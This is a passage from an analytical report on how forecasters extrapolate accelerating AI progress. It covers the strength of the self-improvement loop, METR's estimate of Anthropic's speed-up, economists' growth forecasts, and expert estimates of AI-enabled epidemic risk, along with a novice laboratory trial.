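After three doublings the accelerating curve is only two months ahead, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. The thirtieth doubling takes about ten days. Without a limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. This is impossible, so a forecaster has to decide what stops the doublings from getting shorter. The last column assumes that no doubling takes less than three months. This limit barely changes the time needed for the first ten doublings but adds more than three years to the time needed for 30.

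The forecast also depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling gets. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10% less, with no limit, 30 doublings would take 110 months instead of 67. Laboratory experiments have mostly used constant, falling or random growth rates, so we know little about how people intuitively extend a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

### What decides whether the loop accelerates

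Whether AI progress speeds itself up depends first on how much progress extra research effort produces. Ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see the same pattern in AI, where each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. AI progress accelerates only if AI adds research effort quickly enough to outweigh this growing difficulty.

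The speedup also depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI does 80% of a project 12 times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/12 ≈ 0.27 of the original time, so it finishes 3.75 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project could finish only five times as fast.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company gets many more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments, the extra researchers may achieve little. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and experimental compute can replace each other, but their findings were inconclusive.

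Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He considers this implausible because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes; they would need several rounds of design and testing. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools allow people and machines to use in parallel.

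If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology improves, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately, but he treats this as a large one-time gain. Nobody has properly measured how fast the ceiling rises.

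Finally, an improvement takes time to feed back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model, alongside the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of progress. If each pass through the loop made research 20% faster, two passes a year would make it 44% faster after a year, while monthly passes would make it about nine times as fast.

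### What 18 forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey called this a threefold acceleration.

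The question measured growth between two models by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms available when the earlier one was developed. The team could spend about three months adapting those algorithms to the larger scale. An imaginary panel of experts would judge whether two models performed equally well, based on the models' economic value.

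This threshold is higher than it may sound. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a million-fold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year, not 30-fold. METR saw signs in the written rationales that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to start growing much faster. They considered improvements in post-training, the stage that turns a base language model into a more useful system, most likely to speed up.

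If those views about the components are right, the combined acceleration is harder to achieve. Suppose the tenfold growth came from 4-fold growth in compute and 2.5-fold progress in algorithms, including post-training. If compute still grows 4-fold, algorithms have to improve 250-fold a year to reach 1,000-fold overall, which is six times their old rate on a logarithmic scale. A threefold overall acceleration therefore requires a sixfold acceleration in algorithms, the part that forecasters thought could speed up. Someone who judged the threefold figure without working this out might have given it too high a probability.

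The survey also asked how various test results would change the forecasts. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecasts would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would hardly change the forecasts, because many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

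The experts' increase from 20% to 20.5% is surprisingly small. Someone who gave 20.5% if AI achieved the month-long result and 5% if it didn't would have to be about 97% sure that AI would achieve it to give 20% overall. The experts may have thought the result was weak evidence about acceleration. But these are medians of only eight people's answers, so they don't show that anyone was incoherent.

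The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' were above 18%.

This gap remained even when forecasters assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' figures stayed low. For example, tripling would raise a risk of 0.4% to 1.2% and a risk of 18% to 54%. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, which they expected to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it implied artificial general intelligence. They also doubted that energy use would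 change so much, because they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such extreme effects.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Models of the loop replace some of this judgement with measurements. Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 was an early formal attempt. In it AI gradually takes over research, so its dates depend heavily on how much AI can already do, as Crox's recalculation showed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, looks instead for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. This happens when the strength of the loop exceeds 1:

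strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

Each term gives the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and sets the last term at 6.5. The loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, raises research effort by about 15%.

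For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and researchers' labour is only one part of research effort.

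A loop that can't sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. If human labour, computing power and other outside inputs keep growing at steady rates, the paper's assumptions imply that growth in effective compute eventually settles at 1 / (1 − strength) times its rate without the loop. The table applies this formula to different productivity gains over the same 16 points.

| Productivity gain from AI | Strength of the loop | Eventual growth compared with no loop |
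|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |

The paper takes the gains of 1.4 and 2 times from a METR survey of technical workers. They help explain why estimates of the loop differ so much. The technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). On the paper's scale this is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the strength that the smallest productivity gain gives. At a fourfold gain, the loop would need to be only 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself.

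Other inputs could put the loop's strength above the threshold or well below it. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. If research effort still triples each year, that would raise the return to research to 2.1 and the strength at a fourfold gain to about 1.2. But research effort may be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the strength falls to about 0.4.

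The strength of the feedback probably isn't constant either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expects research effort to respond more strongly to capability gains as models improve, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the effect of the latest point.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

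METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Overall, METR estimated that progress had become about twice as fast, but it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

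METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. If so, algorithms and training data must account for all of it. In the earlier example, compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows tenfold. Doubling that pace means 100-fold growth a year. With compute still growing 4-fold, algorithms would have to improve 25-fold a year, which is 3.5 times their old rate on a logarithmic scale. Either work on algorithms and data sped up far more than twofold, or the index overstates how much the models improved.

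METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

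A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would double the pace and hold it there, but a loop whose strength will later exceed 1 could look the same for now. A one-time improvement could also produce a faster trend for a while. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures in April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models (*The future of AI*). A single jump when Claude Mythos arrived could still explain the data from Anthropic's public models alone. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out this explanation. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

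METR's estimate also doesn't settle the 2025 survey question. To count, even a threefold pace, the top of METR's range, would have to last two years and be measured against the pace from 2018 to 2024, but METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025.

### How forecasters reacted

Several prominent forecasters had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as they did (thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). These forecasters knew about the feedback loop and had thought about it in detail, but they seem to have expected it to become strong later, or other trends to slow down.

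The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research rapidly accelerates progress. Its forecasters calculated that, if METR's estimates are correct, AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of that scenario. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI system that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

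One report can plausibly change a forecast by three years, because small differences in the assumed acceleration have large effects. In the doubling example, the thirtieth doubling came 43 months earlier when each doubling took 10% less time than the last, rather than 5% less. If METR's estimate turned out to be 1.3 times instead of 2, or if the acceleration levelled off, the same kind of model could make the forecast date years later.

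### Measurements of automated research

Developers have published several measures of how much research their systems can do, and most of them show rapid improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark 15 months later. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026. According to LifeArchitect.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 58% on OpenAI's index of real AI research work, including debugging, 16.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5.

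These results don't translate directly into faster progress. Reproducing a paper is useful, but researchers also have to decide what to try next. The same problem affects METR's expenditure horizon, a measure of when AI agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the horizon shows a lot about what AI can do alone but very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that speedup would require comparing the same researchers working with and without AI.

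METR (2026) ran experiments on how AI affects the speed of open-source software developers. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, equivalent to working 1.2 times as fast, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, and that interval also included zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because some developers and tasks dropped out of the experiment, possibly those that would have benefited most from AI.

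Self-reports give much larger numbers. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would be enough to push the loop past the threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* if it came from a rise of less than about 4.5 points on the ECI. But METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal polls, and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace.

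Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that measures based on benchmarks mislead forecasters, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. In data from OpenAI and Google on real internal work, AI systems could manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. If research depends mainly on such work, AI should speed up its own progress less than benchmark scores suggest.

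Naam's evidence and METR's may both be accurate. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released anything as detailed, while METR studied only Anthropic. Also, systems that still fail at long, messy projects can speed up research by doing many short tasks under supervision. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly work this way, with AI as an assistant. But Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating, and METR's report is evidence against that.

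### Disagreement about inputs and about the mathematics

Some of this disagreement is about inputs. Naam and the September paper give different answers for how much stronger the loop must become to sustain itself, and the difference could come largely from their estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Better data could narrow that gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for AI companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research, along with the training compute of recent models.

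Other disagreements concern the equations, and past data may fit more than one of them. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. The usual formula makes capability depend on A · T, so better algorithms can keep improving AI even if compute stops growing. An appendix to the paper considers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

In this formula, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would stall at T², however much research AI systems did. Algorithms and compute have grown together in the past, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of the two formulas is right.

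Trammell's ceiling on parallel work also changes the equations. A forecaster could accept every measured growth rate and still expect no explosion if too little research can happen at once. The paper also raises the possibility that AI progress could accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, but not on most other work. Forecasters who treat AI capability as a single quantity can't represent that outcome. According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about such skills. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went quickly from unreliable arithmetic to solving major problems, so he expects a similarly sudden improvement in research.

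*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that new data may not resolve these conflicts because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Faster progress at one company, for example, would fit most of the models, at least for a while. Trammell suggests testing one of these assumptions by giving growing numbers of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and finding the number beyond which adding more stops helping. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can change.

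## Do forecasters carry AI capability growth through to deployment and health risk?

AI progress, even if it speeds itself up, affects the economy or public health only after organisations can afford an AI system, decide to use it and reorganise work around it. Each of these steps has its own growth curve. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to become far more capable by 2030 and still expect economic growth to barely change. The forecaster may have carefully judged that adoption will be slow, or may never have connected the two forecasts. To tell which, researchers have to ask the same people about both capability and its consequences.

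### The steps between capability and effect

The first steps combine as a product:

work AI does = work AI can do × part of it where AI is cheaper × part of that which organisations have handed over

Suppose AI can do 20% of all work, is cheaper than people for half of that, and organisations have handed over a fifth of the cheaper half. AI then does 2% of all work. If it improves until it can do 80% of work and the other two shares stay the same, it does 8%. Improving further, until it can do all work, would raise that only to 10%, while full adoption of the work it does more cheaply would raise it to 40%. Once AI is very capable, its effects depend mostly on the slower steps of becoming cheaper than people and being adopted.

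Adoption also takes time. If a new system spreads along an S-curve from 1% of potential users to 50% in ten years, it has reached only 9% after five. Part of the delay comes from complementary investment, meaning the other spending needed to make a technology useful, such as on new software, training, data centres and electricity. Some of this investment is happening quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that five large technology companies had capital expenditure of $448 billion in 2025. Reorganising an office or a hospital is harder to speed up with money.

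Slow adoption particularly reduces economic growth because growth measures how fast output changes rather than its level. If AI eventually raises output by 10%, it adds about 1.9 percentage points to yearly growth if the gain arrives over five years, but only 0.5 points if it takes 20.

Economists who have estimated the whole chain disagree widely. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thinks most tasks AI can currently help with are worth little or hard to automate reliably.

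### Large advances in AI, ordinary growth

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent eight hours on average forecasting the US economy. They also gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

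- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, so price is no obstacle in the scenarios. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or integration problems could still delay adoption.

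On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows median forecasts of yearly economic growth, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario.

| | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
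| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Without any assumption about AI, every group expected growth up to 2030 to be close to the recent average of 2.4%. This was slightly more optimistic than most official and commercial forecasts, which were around 2%.

The economists expected large changes if AI progress is rapid. Their growth forecasts for this scenario imply a 2050 economy 25% larger than their all-things-considered forecasts do. They also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, to fall from about 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. But growth of 3.5% would still be below the 1951 to 1973 average of 4.06%. No group's median forecast came close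 to the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed.

### Do the answers contradict each other?

The economists' growth forecasts fit together well. Weighting the forecast for each scenario by the scenario's probability gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

which matches their direct forecast. The next table does the same for other outcomes in 2030.

| Economists' forecasts for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Direct forecast |
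|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth a year | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity a year | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The direct forecasts of productivity and assisted hours are lower than the scenario forecasts imply. For assisted hours, this may be because respondents gave medians, and a small chance of a much higher outcome raises an average more than a median. That less easily explains the productivity forecast, which equals the forecast for the slow scenario even though economists thought faster progress more likely than not. Rounding to the nearest half point could have produced the difference in productivity.

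Some of the agreement results from the survey's design. Karger and colleagues checked for contradictions, invited respondents to revise their answers and removed some forecasts that remained inconsistent. They report that this changed the group results only a little.

The researchers also checked whether people's ranges were wide enough to fit their own forecasts for each scenario. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.5% on average across all scenarios. The difference between the scenarios alone implies a standard deviation of about 1.75 percentage points, so an overall standard deviation of 1 point would be incoherent. In the paper's table of excluded forecasts, the incoherent share for growth to 2030 is 7% for economists, 17% for superforecasters and 38% for the public. The paper's text gives a higher range for economists, 11% to 21%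 across all questions. Some of these cases may result from the distributions the researchers fitted to people's answers.

The mismatch is larger between forecasts of different outcomes within a scenario. Output equals output per hour times hours worked, so output growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours. Economists expected productivity to grow 1.2 percentage points a year faster in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. They also expected lower labor force participation by 2030, 59.3% of adults instead of 61.5%, which would reduce growth in total hours by about 0.7 points a year if hours per worker stayed the same. Together, these forecasts imply that the economy would grow about 0.5 points a year faster in the rapid scenario, but the economists forecast a difference of 1.3 points.

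This check is rough because it uses group medians and ignores that people who still have jobs might work longer hours. But economists may have included AI's effect on productivity in their output forecasts while neglecting the effect of people leaving work. If so, their growth forecast for rapid progress is too high given their other answers, whereas exponential growth bias would make it too low.

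### Is slow adoption a good explanation?

Economists' written comments suggest that they considered the steps between AI capability and economic growth. Their most common reason for modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to measurably affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

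This explanation fits the years to 2030 well. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so organisations would have little time to use the most advanced systems before the forecast period ends. Even in this scenario, economists expected generative AI to assist only 24.2% of work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024.

Their productivity forecasts also imply that each of those hours brings only a modest gain, even though the AI systems surpass people at most tasks. If AI-assisted work accounts for the whole productivity difference between the slow and rapid scenarios, an assisted hour produces about 38% more than an unassisted one.

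Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for the 2050 growth forecasts. In the rapid scenario, economists expected AI to assist 62% of work hours by 2050 but forecast economic growth of only 3.5%. They may have thought that much of the gain would already have arrived, or that a smaller workforce would hold output back. Superforecasters expected AI to assist only 33% of hours but forecast faster growth, 4.0%. Either they expected more output from each assisted hour or from AI working without people, or they never compared the two answers.

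Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey displayed it prominently. If so, the forecasts could be coherent but still too low.

Economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with the other economists'. In February 2026, members of another group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, thought rapid progress more likely than the economists did but forecast much the same economic outcomes. Doubling the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 28% should raise an economist's growth forecast by only about 0.14 points, because growth in that scenario is about one point higher than in the others.

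For the same reason, economists' views on AI progress explain little of their disagreement about growth. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance in their forecasts to 2030, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI, not economics. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite, but acknowledge that two people may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario. Under their method, that difference would count as a disagreement about economics.

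These answers also help to interpret the low probability that the XPT's superforecasters gave transformative AI. The XPT didn't ask how likely an economic transformation would be if the technology arrived, but Karger and colleagues came close to asking this. Even when assuming rapid AI progress, their superforecasters gave a median 90th percentile of 7% for US growth in 2045–2049, less than half the 15% world growth that the XPT required. Doubts that the technology would lead to such growth could therefore explain much of the XPT result. The two surveys had different participants, though, and Karger and colleagues asked about US rather than world growth.

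No one will be able to score these forecasts for years, and early data on jobs are ambiguous. Karger and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment had fallen among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else could have caused it.

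### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

AI can cause an epidemic only if a model provides useful help, someone who wants to do harm can act on it, and safeguards fail. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised it for 13 hypothetical advances in large language models.

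The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if, in early 2026, AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Some other advances raised it by a similar amount, and superforecasters gave similar answers.

The two figures are consistent only if the experts thought the advance unlikely. If p is its probability and r is the risk without it,

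0.3% = p · 1.5% + (1 − p) · r

Even if r were zero, p could be at most 20%. If r were 0.2%, p would be about 8%. Most of the experts expected the advances between 2030 and 2040, which is consistent with this.

In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. Language models had probably also reached a second milestone by April 2025, on long written questions about biological threats. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, an error of more than five years on one step made the 2028 risk forecast too low by a factor of five.

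Later forecasters again put the risk at 0.3%, not 1.5%. That was the median forecast for 2028 among 77 people the institute surveyed after August 2025 for Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The definition of the event was slightly broader, also counting an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents weren't the same group, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. Some may not have known about the test result, or may have expected safeguards to contain the risk. Matching virologists on a test may also seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has done it and no epidemic has followed.

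The experts forecast much lower risk with safeguards in place. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if models were also protected against people tricking them into giving dangerous help, and companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. The two measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. The 0.4% forecast assumes that governments and companies adopt the measures and that the measures work.

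*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the steps from capability to harm. In its model, if AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack, the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. A summary page with the same title gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both increases are six- to sevenfold, close to the fivefold increase in the experts' direct forecasts. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians, with great uncertainty.

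In the model, the rise to 1.0% adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 14 times the threshold in the institute's survey. Two forecasters could agree on every probability and still disagree greatly about expected harm if they assume different death tolls per epidemic.

### When novices used AI in a laboratory

One step in this chain is whether AI helps inexperienced people do more in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, they studied 153 novices, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models of mid-2025.

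In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis that pooled results from all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success or more than doubled it.

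Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the result. The table shows the median predictions of how many novices would complete the main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters overestimated how well novices would do, and overestimated AI's help even more. Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, but they too expected AI to double the rate. With only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

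The participants' changing beliefs may help explain the error. Over the weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone who knows how well a model answers test questions may overlook how hard it is for a novice to get a correct answer from the model and act on that answer.

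Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices. These two errors could offset each other and leave a forecast of overall risk about right, as errors did in British lay people's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths.

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is reasonable because the trial tested one step with models that were already getting old.

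Parry and colleagues also asked about imaginary results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median risk was 0.3%. At 25% it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. At first sight forecasters seem to have damped the effect, since a fivefold rise in success only about doubled the risk. But a simple sum fits the answers well:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate

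On this reading, 0.2% is the risk from everything that doesn't involve novices, including accidents at professional laboratories. A fivefold improvement for novices multiplies only the risk that involves them, so the total rises less than fivefold. The forecast for 50% success is also close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier study gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

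The forecasters expected slow progress in real repeats of the trial. Their median forecast for the success rate of people with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected for a single small trial. If novices' success with AI lags the models' test results by a year or two, the 2030 forecast will be much too low, as the forecasts for the virology test were.

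## Does forecasting skill shown on other subjects carry over to AI?

The biology surveys included superforecasters and virologists, and both groups misjudged how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. The best test of whether forecasting skill carries over would be to have the same people forecast an epidemic and AI progress, then compare their accuracy. None of the epidemic studies described earlier scored its participants on AI. The XPT covered both pandemics and AI, but the questions scored so far don't include the course of an epidemic. The evidence is therefore indirect, coming from scored AI forecasts and from checking how well a simple extrapolation would have done.

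### The XPT's first scored forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities participants gave in 2022 to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
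| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If these are the probabilities of progress at least that fast, well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups averaged far below that, and the superforecasters were lower.

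Language models improved at all four tasks together, so the forecasters made something closer to one large error than four. That makes it hard to say how either group would do on a different AI question. Multiplying each group's figures gives combined odds of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but those odds would hold only if the four results were independent.

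Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts were in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Superforecasters' smaller errors on other subjects presumably offset their larger errors on AI. For example, they were more accurate than the experts on green hydrogen and direct air capture, where progress was slow.

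The experts' advantage on AI is hard to interpret. They may have understood language models better, or they may have been generally optimistic about AI in a period when optimistic forecasts proved more accurate. People who work on a technology may expect more from it than outsiders do, which makes them look more skilled when progress is fast than when it is slow.

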